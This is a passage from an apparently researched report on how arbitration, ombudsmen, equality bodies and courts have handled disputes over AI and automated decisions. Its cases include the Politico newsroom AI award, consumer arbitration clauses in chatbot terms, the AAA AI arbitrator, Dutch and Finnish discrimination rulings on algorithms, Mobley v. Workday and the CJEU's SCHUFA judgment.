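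Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, obtained the transcript. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, relays its account of the testimony by Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief. Schatz admitted that he would not publish some of Report Builder's output as articles, because it did "not reflect reality". But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" and was not subject to the newsroom's standards, because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. According to MediaPost's *AI Fail* (2025), he also said that a report was not an article.

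Management had a reasonable point about the wording, since a subscriber who orders a report on a niche policy is not obviously helping Politico to gather news. But the absence of editorial review is a poor defence to a clause that requires human oversight. If the arbitrator had accepted it, Politico could have avoided the clause by giving each new tool to its engineers. The German clinic made a similar argument when it blamed the contractor that had built its chatbot.

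The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either product. Live Summaries had appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing, and Politico had not corrected their errors. Report Builder had produced 500-word reports with headlines and citations to journalists' work. No editor had checked these reports, and they contained "glaring errors". He concluded that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances" could not yet rival human work.

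That last remark is based on two products from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may already have made it outdated. The finding about notice will last longer because it doesn't depend on how well the tools wrote.

No published text of the award was known as of early December 2026. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025, Press Gazette) attributed the findings to the union and printed a statement in which Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief said they respected the decision. Other publishers therefore know the outcome mainly from the winning side's summary. It does not explain how the arbitrator answered the argument about newsgathering, which is probably what a publisher with a similar clause would most want to know.

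The two sides then spent about six months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would shut down Report Builder and not bring back Live Summaries. Report Builder seems to have stayed available for about 14 months, including half a year after the arbitrator found that it broke the contract. In the French cases where judges suspended AI tools, the remedy followed the ruling much more quickly.

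The shutdown also went further than the contract required. Politico could have introduced the same products lawfully if it had given notice, bargained and had editors check the output. It gave them up in a settlement, so the shutdown is not a ruling that bars newsrooms from using AI to write summaries.

### Other contracts and other newsrooms

NewsGuild called the Politico award an important precedent for the whole American news industry. The newspaper company McClatchy soon tested that precedent by introducing a "content scaling agent" in the first half of 2026. The tool summarizes McClatchy reporters' articles and, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* (2026), runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Staff at the Sacramento Bee learned of it when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own article.

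Many NewsGuild contracts require notice of new technology, normally 30 days (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*). Unions at McClatchy papers in Sacramento, Idaho and Washington State, and at the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, filed grievances. No arbitration award was known by early December. *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that by then the company was requiring reporters at five of these papers to use its AI tool at least once a week and planned to give verbal warnings to those who refused.

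The Politico award may still help these unions at a hearing, but it did not lead McClatchy to give notice first. In September 2026 the company also laid off at least 90 unionised employees, including 10 of the 18 reporters at the Idaho Statesman. By the time an arbitrator decides whether the journalists were entitled to notice, many of them will have left.

Journalists got a quicker result by refusing to put their names on the summaries. Managers in many newsrooms accepted this and used editors' names instead. Columbia Journalism Review compared how two McClatchy papers labelled the tool's output. The Sacramento Bee, whose contract has AI provisions, named the editor, while the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, named the reporter. Readers of the two papers see different labels on the same software's output because of the Bee's contract.

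An award on one notice clause may not help a union whose clause has slightly different wording. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) summarises a non-AI dispute in which the transport company Transdev created a supervisor's post without telling the union. The contract required ten days' notice of bulletins about new policies or procedures. Arbitrator Richard Horn ruled that a new post was not a policy or procedure, so the union lost. An employer could make the same argument about a new AI tool.

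A Canadian award shows that general wording can also help employees. In Ontario, a union representing 14,000 staff at 57 hospitals wanted a clause requiring notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. The dispute went to interest arbitration under a provincial statute, which meant that a board wrote the terms of the next agreement instead of interpreting the current one. On 17 August 2026 the board refused the clause because it considered the existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

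The union lost on the clause, but the award's interpretation of the old article will make it hard for a hospital to argue that the article does not apply to AI. The award is also on CanLII, a free legal database, where unions and employers with similar articles can read it. It is therefore a more reliable guide for outsiders than the better-known Politico award, although it binds only the hospitals and the union.

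Unions can also copy a clause without waiting for an arbitrator to interpret it. The teachers' union AFT (2026) gives its local branches model AI wording and directs them to the UC Berkeley Labor Center's searchable inventory of technology clauses. One of its examples is a 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which bars layoffs of union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI. An arbitrator could enforce this without deciding whether AI was a major change in circumstances, as the Chinese courts had to. The clause would be harder to apply in cases like the designer's in Rome, where AI was only part of the explanation.

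Only employees with a union can rely on such clauses. In 2022, about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by Columbia Journalism Review. For other workers and nearly all customers, the company writes any arbitration clause.

### The terms of a chatbot account

Someone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms without negotiating them. OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* requires users to raise a complaint with the company first. If the two sides have not resolved it within 60 days, either may start arbitration. Users may opt out of arbitration, but someone who has never had a dispute has little reason to think of doing so.

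The terms also contain a class waiver, by which each user gives up the right to join others in a single lawsuit. The waiver matters most when many people each lose a small amount. In the invented example of the airline whose chatbot misled 1,000 customers, a class action could recover the whole 300,000 dollars instead of the 6,000 owed to the 20 who brought their own claims. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that companies can enforce such waivers, and it has since repeatedly rejected state laws that tried to limit arbitration, according to *Private Power Public Harm* (2025), a report from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group.

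A case filed on 5 May 2026 may show whether OpenAI's arbitration clause is enforceable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* (2026), a law firm article, describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let third parties secretly collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The claimant estimates that the class has millions of members. The claim relies partly on California privacy law, with damages of 5,000 dollars per violation, so damages for one violation for each of a million users would total 5 billion dollars. No ruling on the arbitration clause was known as of early December 2026. If the court enforces the clause, the claimant will have to pursue one small claim in private, and other companies that run chatbots may not find out whether the alleged data sharing was legal.

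Often the first dispute is over who decides whether the arbitration clause applies. A "delegation clause" gives that decision to the arbitrator. National Law Review describes a federal lawsuit over data collection by the gaming platform Roblox. The company's 2025 terms had a clear delegation clause, so an arbitrator would decide such questions for later claims. The 2023 terms had none, so the judge examined the earlier claims and found that the arbitration agreement covered them. The claimants also argued that the agreements were unconscionable. Under California law, they had to show that both the way the contract was made and its contents were unfair, which is difficult when a company offers an opt-out.

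Because an arbitrator's power comes from a contract, claims by or against anyone outside that contract are harder to send to arbitration. *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* (Riley, 2025) covers a suit against such an outsider. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft over its cloud computing deal with OpenAI, and Microsoft replied that they were trying to avoid the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms. A related problem arose in Kroskey, where the terms of service named Elevate Labs but not its affiliate and co-defendant, MindSnacks.

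The position is simpler for victims who never used the service. Campact and the Munich publishers had not agreed to arbitrate over false statements by Grok or Google, and an American victim in their position could normally go to court. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over her son's death after he used a chatbot, a federal judge also gave public reasons. Public rulings on chatbots may therefore come disproportionately from cases brought by people who were not the paying customer, while disputes over wrong answers to account holders are decided privately in arbitration. Schauer's warning about unrepresentative cases applies here because the company's own terms help determine which disputes reach court, a reason he did not discuss.

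### Thousands of claims at once

Claimants' lawyers use mass arbitration to get around class waivers. One law firm files hundreds or thousands of individual claims against the same company at about the same time. Companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration, so the bill can be large before anyone has considered the merits. If fees were, hypothetically, $2,000 per claim, 1,000 claims would cost the company $2 million.

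The Institute for Legal Reform wants judges, legislators and arbitration providers to curb mass arbitration. Companies fairly complain that the fees can push them to settle even weak claims. But they chose individual arbitration to avoid class actions, so it is hard to sympathise when customers bring the individual claims the contract still allows.

OpenAI's terms deal with the problem by grouping claims. Law Insider's *Common use of Batch Arbitration Clause in Contracts*, a collection of contract wording, reproduces a clause that applies when the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 substantially similar claims within 90 days. The private provider NAM divides the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. The 1,000 claims in the example would become 20 batches, and at 2,000 dollars per batch the company would pay 40,000 dollars.

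Batching makes it cheaper to hear all the claims but removes most of the financial pressure that made mass arbitration effective. It also does little to settle the law, because twenty arbitrators could give different answers to the same question about the same chatbot, and none would have to follow the others. A court hearing a class action would give one answer, usually in public, and the losing side could appeal.

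### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, one of the largest providers, now uses AI to draft decisions. It announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that the system would take two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it, and either can choose to have a human arbitrator throughout instead.

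The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains the procedure. The parties submit their claims and evidence, and the AI system summarises them. Each party then checks the summary and can correct any misunderstanding before it affects the result. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the documents. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) quotes the association as saying that the human arbitrator remains responsible for the decision.

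The protection from this review depends on how often the arbitrator disagrees with the draft. An arbitrator who reads a fluent draft with citations may find it easier to approve it than to start again, and a losing party might argue in court that nobody had really decided the case. The association could answer much of this criticism by publishing how often its arbitrators change a draft's outcome.

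In its fact sheet (American Arbitration Association, 2025), the association advertises savings of at least 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. The fact sheet dates from October 2025, a month before the system launched, so the figures cannot come from customers' disputes on the finished system. Little evidence has appeared since. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, reported in March that the system had processed its first official case. No figures on completed cases were known by early December.

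Construction companies run little risk from this procedure if they have chosen it and can check the summaries with their lawyers. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that it is uncertain whether parties will trust the system enough to extend it to other disputes, and that the association has asked market participants which kind should come next. Small consumer claims would be an obvious candidate because many can be decided on documents alone. But a customer who accepted the system in an app's terms would have consented in a much weaker sense than a building contractor who chose it.

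### Cost, speed and expertise

Supporters of arbitration say it is cheaper and faster than court, and that the parties can choose an arbitrator who knows their industry. The cost argument is strong for an American customer with a claim of a few hundred dollars, who may pay little and attend by video. It is weaker where a public tribunal already offers the same. Moffatt, for example, won a published decision against Air Canada without a lawyer.

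The Politico journalists waited 15 months from their first grievance to the award, about as long as Moffatt waited for a decision after buying the tickets. The comparison is rough because the journalists' case was more complicated and had a hearing with witnesses, but it gives no reason to assume that private arbitrators settle questions about AI sooner than public tribunals.

The best argument for arbitration is expertise. The Politico arbitrator heard from a senior editor and compared the AI output with the newsroom's own standards, whereas Rivers had no evidence of how Air Canada had tested its chatbot. An arbitrator with such evidence could tell other newsrooms how much human editing is enough, or when a test becomes a launch. The AI arbitrator might make detailed reasons easier to produce, since it drafts them in every case. Confidentiality would then be the main obstacle to publishing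 them, but the parties could remove names and commercial details.

When awards are not published, the company that arbitrates repeatedly gains the most. If a bank arbitrates 40 complaints about the same chatbot, it sees all 40 awards, while each customer sees only one. The bank can repeat the arguments that succeeded and settle complaints that resemble the ones it lost. The next customer cannot learn from the earlier awards, and neither can other banks with similar chatbots.

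## Ombudsmen and equality bodies on automated decisions

Ombudsmen and equality bodies conduct their own investigations and often publish their findings, which can reduce the advantage a company gains from arbitrating many similar complaints in private. A person refused credit by a program can usually complain to one of these bodies without paying a fee, hiring a lawyer or knowing how the program works.

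The office checks that it may deal with the complaint and asks the organisation for its side. Many offices can also demand documents, such as, in an automated case, the list of factors in a score, records of earlier decisions and the supplier's test results. The office then recommends or orders a remedy, and may use what it has learned to advise a whole sector. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, tells employers that they are responsible when their recruitment software discriminates. Employers can read this advice before any applicant complains, so it partly serves as a rule set in advance.

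The power to investigate matters most when a bias shows up only across many decisions, because the complainant has seen just one. EU discrimination law also helps complainants who cannot examine how a system works. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate.

### A credit score in Finland

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he was in his thirties, spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated rural area. He asked the company to justify its decision, then took the matter to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman.

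The lender gave fewer points to people from groups in which bad credit records were more common, so men scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers. Age and place of residence also affected the score. The lender had not looked at the man's own finances, so he could do nothing to improve his result.

The ombudsman could not prohibit the practice and asked the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal to do so. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds in combination. The company had used these characteristics without assessing the customer's individual financial situation, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros, which the company would have to pay only if it continued.

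The tribunal did not reject all use of statistics. A lender that examines someone's income and debts still has to predict repayment from the experience of earlier borrowers. But income and debts are facts about the applicant's own ability to pay, whereas his first language indicated only how other people who spoke it had behaved. The ruling is very clear about what a lender may not do, but it is less useful for judging a score that leaves out gender and uses shopping habits that differ between men and women.

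In 2019 a second authority, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, ordered the lender Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed personal data when assessing creditworthiness. The company also had to tell the complainant about the logic of its automated decision-making, the part this played in the credit decision and the consequences for him, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled on credit scoring too.

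### Exam software in Amsterdam

The Dutch Institute's rulings are advisory, and it cannot impose fines. One of its first cases about an algorithm was brought by Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. During the pandemic, the university held exams online and used a program called Proctorio to watch for cheating. It sometimes failed to detect Pocornie's face, and occasionally ejected her from an exam with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark".

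The university rejected Pocornie's complaint. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university blamed an unstable internet connection and passed on the supplier's assurance that an external investigation had found nothing wrong. Pocornie could not inspect the software or that investigation, but she could describe her experience and point to research showing that face-detection systems often work less well on darker skin.

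In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Institute accepted that this was enough to establish a suspicion of discrimination and gave the university ten weeks to disprove it. Privacy-Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd* presents this as the first time anyone had substantiated a suspicion of discrimination by an algorithm. Without the shift in the burden of proof, the complaint would probably have failed at this point, because the university and its supplier held nearly all the evidence.

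In October 2023 the Institute reached a different result on the software, finding that the university had now shown that Proctorio had not disadvantaged Pocornie more than students with lighter skin (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*). Her glasses were another possible explanation for the errors. The two rulings are consistent because the interim ruling decided only who had to produce evidence, not whether the software was racist. The final ruling does not establish that the software works equally well for all dark-skinned students.

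The Institute did find discrimination in how the university had treated the complaint, which it left for seven months. The university apologised, and Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university's board would review the complaints procedure and reconsider whether remote exams were wise. The ruling gave the supplier no reason to change the software.

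In its final ruling, the Institute did not blame the university for failing to have the software checked for discrimination beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's own information. This is the least reliable part of the ruling for other deployers. The leniency is understandable in an emergency, but a university choosing exam software today has time to ask for test results and would be unwise to depend on it. If every deployer could rely on its supplier's assurances, the advice that employers are responsible for their recruitment software would mean little.

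### A dating app that asked first

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month, asked the Institute whether its own algorithm was discriminatory. Dutch law lets an organisation do this before anyone complains. In a survey, some users had said they saw too little ethnic diversity among their suggested matches, and the company's own check suggested that its algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often.

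Breeze said that most of its users were light-skinned, and it assumed that people often prefer dates of their own ethnicity. Dark-skinned users would then receive fewer likes on average. Because the algorithm learned from likes and favoured profiles with a high chance of a match, it would show these users less, and they would have fewer chances to be liked. Users cannot get around the algorithm by scrolling further, because Breeze shows each person only a handful of profiles a day.

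On 6 September 2023, the Institute ruled that Breeze's algorithm discriminated indirectly, meaning that an apparently neutral practice particularly disadvantaged a protected group. Unlike the discrimination the Finnish tribunal had found, this was not direct, because the algorithm had no access to photographs or data on ethnicity. The Institute said that Breeze was both allowed and required to correct the effect. Users remained free to prefer whomever they liked.

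No one opposed Breeze in this case, so the Institute accepted the company's account without a statistical analysis. It also did not decide whether Breeze could justify the effect by showing that its algorithm was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think such a defence might succeed, in which case Breeze would not have broken the law. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that dating algorithms discriminate illegally.

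The Institute's decision is more useful on whether a company may correct a biased system. Breeze worried that helping dark-skinned users would count as favouring them, which Dutch law permits only under strict conditions. The Institute answered that showing them as often as everyone else would remove a disadvantage without giving them a privilege. In a legal analysis, Hilde Weerts and colleagues agree with this result, but they think courts applying current EU case law would probably treat such corrections like quotas, which are lawful only within narrow limits. A company that follows the Institute's decision could therefore, in theory, still lose a court case brought by a light-skinned user.

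"As often as everyone else" also leaves open what to measure. Suppose Breeze shows every profile ten times a day, and users like light-skinned people's profiles 10 per cent of the time and dark-skinned people's 5 per cent of the time. Exposure is equal, but a light-skinned user receives one like a day and a dark-skinned user one every two days. To equalise likes, Breeze would have to show dark-skinned users' profiles twice as often, which goes beyond what the Institute approved. Computer scientists have many such measures of fairness, and a system can pass one while failing another.

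Breeze was told what to change, but it is less clear what it eventually changed. Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI* reported that the company was still looking for a solution after the ruling and was inviting outside experts to help. To check how exposure varies by ethnicity, Breeze would need to know its users' ethnicity, but data protection law restricts collecting that information, even after a ruling from an equality body.

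### Job advertisements on Facebook

Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, paid to run real job advertisements in several countries on Facebook, which Meta owns, and checked who saw them. It used neutral wording and pictures and did not target the advertisements by sex. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 per cent of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

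This experiment dealt with a harm that its victims could hardly have noticed, because a woman does not know which vacancies Facebook has not shown her. Meta's ban on targeting job advertisements by gender would not have protected her either, since the company's algorithm chose the audience after the advertiser had placed the advertisement. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, and Global Witness took the findings to the Institute in 2023. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the algorithm as a "black-box" that the two groups wanted the Institute to investigate.

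The figures created a presumption of discrimination, so Meta had to rebut it. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, CNN) reports that the company admitted gender could be one of the algorithm's data points and did not refute that this could promote stereotypes. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found prohibited indirect discrimination. It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, and now had to revise it. The Institute did not find age discrimination, which the complainants had also alleged.

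The fairly clear lesson for other deployers is that a company that lets software distribute job opportunities should measure who receives them, even if it never instructs the software to prefer men or women. The Institute also took a broad view of its reach by treating a paid advertising platform as a "service" under equal-treatment law. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

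The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 after a complaint based on the same research. It gave Meta three months to act, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that the company rejected the finding. A year later, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, called the Dutch decision a precedent in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, but she described no change that Meta had made because of it.

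In the United States, Meta modified its algorithm for housing, employment and credit advertisements after lawsuits. The contrast with the Netherlands is strong evidence that the company can make such changes and that the problem was the Dutch ruling's limited force rather than technical difficulty.

### Public decisions without legal authority

A complaint body can also find that a system needs a law that does not yet exist. For years, Finland's tax authority had issued many assessments without an official looking at them. The software applied fixed rules and did not learn from data, so few people would call it AI today. After complaints about such decisions, Maija Sakslin, a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, examined the whole procedure and gave her decision in November 2019.

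The ombudsman found that Finland's fully automated tax decisions lacked the legal basis the constitution requires. Public authorities may use their powers only on the basis of an act of parliament, and no act dealt precisely enough with such decisions. Finnish officials are also personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, and when no official had handled an assessment, it was unclear who would answer for a mistake.

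As an ombudsman, Sakslin could identify this gap but could not write rules on which decisions a computer may make, and annulling past assessments would have caused chaos. Parliament instead passed general legislation on automated decisions by public authorities, which took effect on 1 May 2023. An authority may now fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already exercised it. People must also be able to ask for a correction free of charge and have a human deal with the request. The software must follow rules that people have set in advance, so a self-learning system cannot make the decision.

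Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee also helped bring about the statute by raising similar objections to government bills that would have allowed automated decisions. But Sakslin's finding concerned a system already in use, which made the matter hard for ministers to ignore. The result combined the strengths of complaints and legislation, since complaints revealed the problem and the statute then covered every authority, including those nobody had complained about.

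A more recent Australian investigation shows why a statute may not be enough. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had also examined the automated welfare-debt scheme known as Robodebt, reported on the cancellation of jobseekers' benefits. Since April 2022 the law had required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the automated process still applied the old rule. More than 900 people lost payments unlawfully before the government stopped the cancellations in 2024. An individual jobseeker could hardly have compared the program with the statute to find the error.

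### Financial ombudsmen

Financial ombudsmen have more power over individual firms than the Dutch Institute has. In the UK and Australia, an ombudsman's final decision binds the bank or insurer if the customer accepts it. A customer can therefore get money back without going to court after a computer wrongly blocks an account or rejects a claim.

But it is hard to extract norms on AI from their decisions, or even to count the relevant ones. The ombudsman asks whether the firm treated its customer fairly. If a bank refused a payment for no good reason, it makes no difference whether an employee or a fraud-detection model did so, and the decision need not mention which. The same goes for Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. This suits the customer, who gets redress without an argument about technology, but a bank will learn little from the decisions about how often it must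 test its fraud model.

Many disputes also end without a published decision. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its ombudsmen's final decisions, but investigators resolve most complaints before that stage. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority generally cannot review how a lender assessed credit risk unless the customer alleges maladministration. Someone in the Finnish applicant's position might therefore have to take a discrimination claim elsewhere. Lenders need some freedom to choose their borrowers, but the exclusion keeps the ombudsman out of one of the areas where automated scoring matters most.

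### Easy to use, easy to ignore

The Dutch Institute received 853 requests for a ruling in 2025 and issued 139 rulings, finding discrimination in 63 per cent of them. Its rulings cannot be enforced, but 77 per cent of the organisations concerned took measures to prevent the discrimination from happening again. *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (Rijkaart, 2025), a letter to parliament from the interior minister, also put the share above three quarters.

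That rate is impressive, but it covers discrimination of every kind, from age limits in job advertisements to access for disabled people. An employer can delete the word "young" from an advert in a minute, whereas changing how Facebook selects audiences could cost Meta advertising revenue. Meta also has much less to fear from a Dutch public body's disapproval than a local university does. Advisory rulings seem to work best on organisations that care about their reputation and can comply cheaply, and worst on large companies whose profits depend on the practice in question.

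An advisory ruling may still have legal consequences. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Dotto that the Meta decision could lead the data protection regulator to impose fines or order changes to particular algorithms, and that campaigners might go to court. A judge would have to consider the Institute's findings, though not necessarily agree with them. The complainants could start from a reasoned decision and Meta's admissions about gender data, which is much more than most claimants have. But they would have to pay for a lawsuit, an expense the free complaint was meant to avoid.

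Finland's system avoids some of this. The rejected borrower complained to an ombudsman, who prepared the case, and a tribunal then prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued. He didn't need a lawyer or a campaigning group that could pay for test advertisements. A fine that size would not trouble Meta, but a legislature could let the tribunal scale fines to a company's turnover while keeping complaints free.

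## Court rulings on automated hiring, credit scoring and harm to users

Finland's tribunal could stop one lender from scoring people by sex and language, but its ruling did not bind courts in other countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret EU law in a way that binds every national court in the EU, and it has done so for credit scores. The best-known American rulings on AI hiring software and on harm to chatbot users have much less formal authority because they came from federal trial judges. No appeals court had ruled in either case by early December 2026.

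### A software company as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the company for discrimination based on race, age and disability. US employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so rejected applicants normally sue the employer. Mobley needed a legal basis for treating Workday, a software developer, as an employer.

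He first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, rejected this because nothing showed that the company recruited candidates. She allowed his second argument, that Workday acted as an agent of its customers. The federal statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Lin found it plausible that the customers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, supported this argument. Lin partly wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, according to a law firm's review, Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Otherwise, both companies could deny responsibility, the employer because it didn't know the program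 was biased and the developer because it hadn't rejected anyone itself.

Whether a developer is an employer's agent depends on what its software does. A recruiter whom an employer pays to read applications and discard the weaker half would be the employer's agent, and under the theory, a developer whose program does the same work is also an agent. A company that only sold the employer a spreadsheet would presumably not be an agent, because the employer would still make every choice.

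Lin made this ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed Mobley's allegations were true and asked whether the law would then give him a claim. She decided that a software company can be an agent, without deciding whether Workday was one.

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It was enough to allege a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" applicants. Seyfarth's review says Lin gave more weight to Mobley's account of the software than to Workday's evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

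The claimants then asked to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. The claimants object to three features: one compares a CV with the job posting, one measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two companies built these features with different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.

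Workday's best argument rests on the differences between its customers, which make it harder to show that one policy affected everyone. Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker because most applicants are unsuccessful wherever they apply. If a program halved older applicants' chances of getting a job from 1 in 50 to 1 in 100, 99 of every 100 would report rejection or silence, compared with 98 without the program. The difference would show only in the success rates of large groups, and according to Workday, the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

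Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. An applicant has little way of knowing which features an employer had switched on. If the court breaks up the collective for this reason, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and Shavell's work on liability suggests that few would.

Mobley relies partly on disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from it. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that two federal appeal courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had agreed, while the California trial court had taken the opposite view in 2017. The age claim was still pending in November 2026. The lawyer Heather Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that little had changed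 after a 6 March order on Workday's request to dismiss parts of the complaint.

Workday also argued that California's discrimination law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it. In June, Judge Lin let those claims continue because the company could be liable for discrimination that occurred at its California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

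| Question in Mobley v. Workday | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is Workday an employment agency? | No, on the facts Mobley alleged |
| Can a software company be an employer's agent? | Yes, according to this trial judge |
| Did Workday act as an agent? | Undecided |
| Can older applicants sue together? | Provisionally yes; hearing on Workday's challenge on 9 March 2027 |
| Can applicants sue as nationwide classes? | Undecided; hearing on the same day |
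| Did the software discriminate against anyone? | Undecided |

The case already suggests that employers should assume they remain responsible for whom their software rejects, and that the supplier may also be liable. They should record which screening features they have switched on, what scores those features give and whether recruiters ever read low-ranked applications, and ask the supplier for results by age, sex and race. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a final ruling against the company could change hiring far more widely than a ruling against one employer. The case leaves open how much a program must do before its maker becomes an agent, especially if the program only ranks candidates and a recruiter makes the final choice.

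### When a score counts as a decision

The CJEU has faced a similar question about credit. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase any she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, a very similar argument to the one Workday makes about employers.

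Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

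Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it. The German court that referred the case found that banks almost always refuse a loan to an applicant with a low score. A score is therefore a decision in itself when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

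The judges' best reason was that any other reading would leave people without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain the refusal, but generally could not, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never objects. A company may still make them if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. If it relies on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person reach a human, give their own view and contest the result. SCHUFA relied on a German statute, and the CJEU left the national court to decide whether that statute qualified. The national court had serious doubts because the statute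 regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

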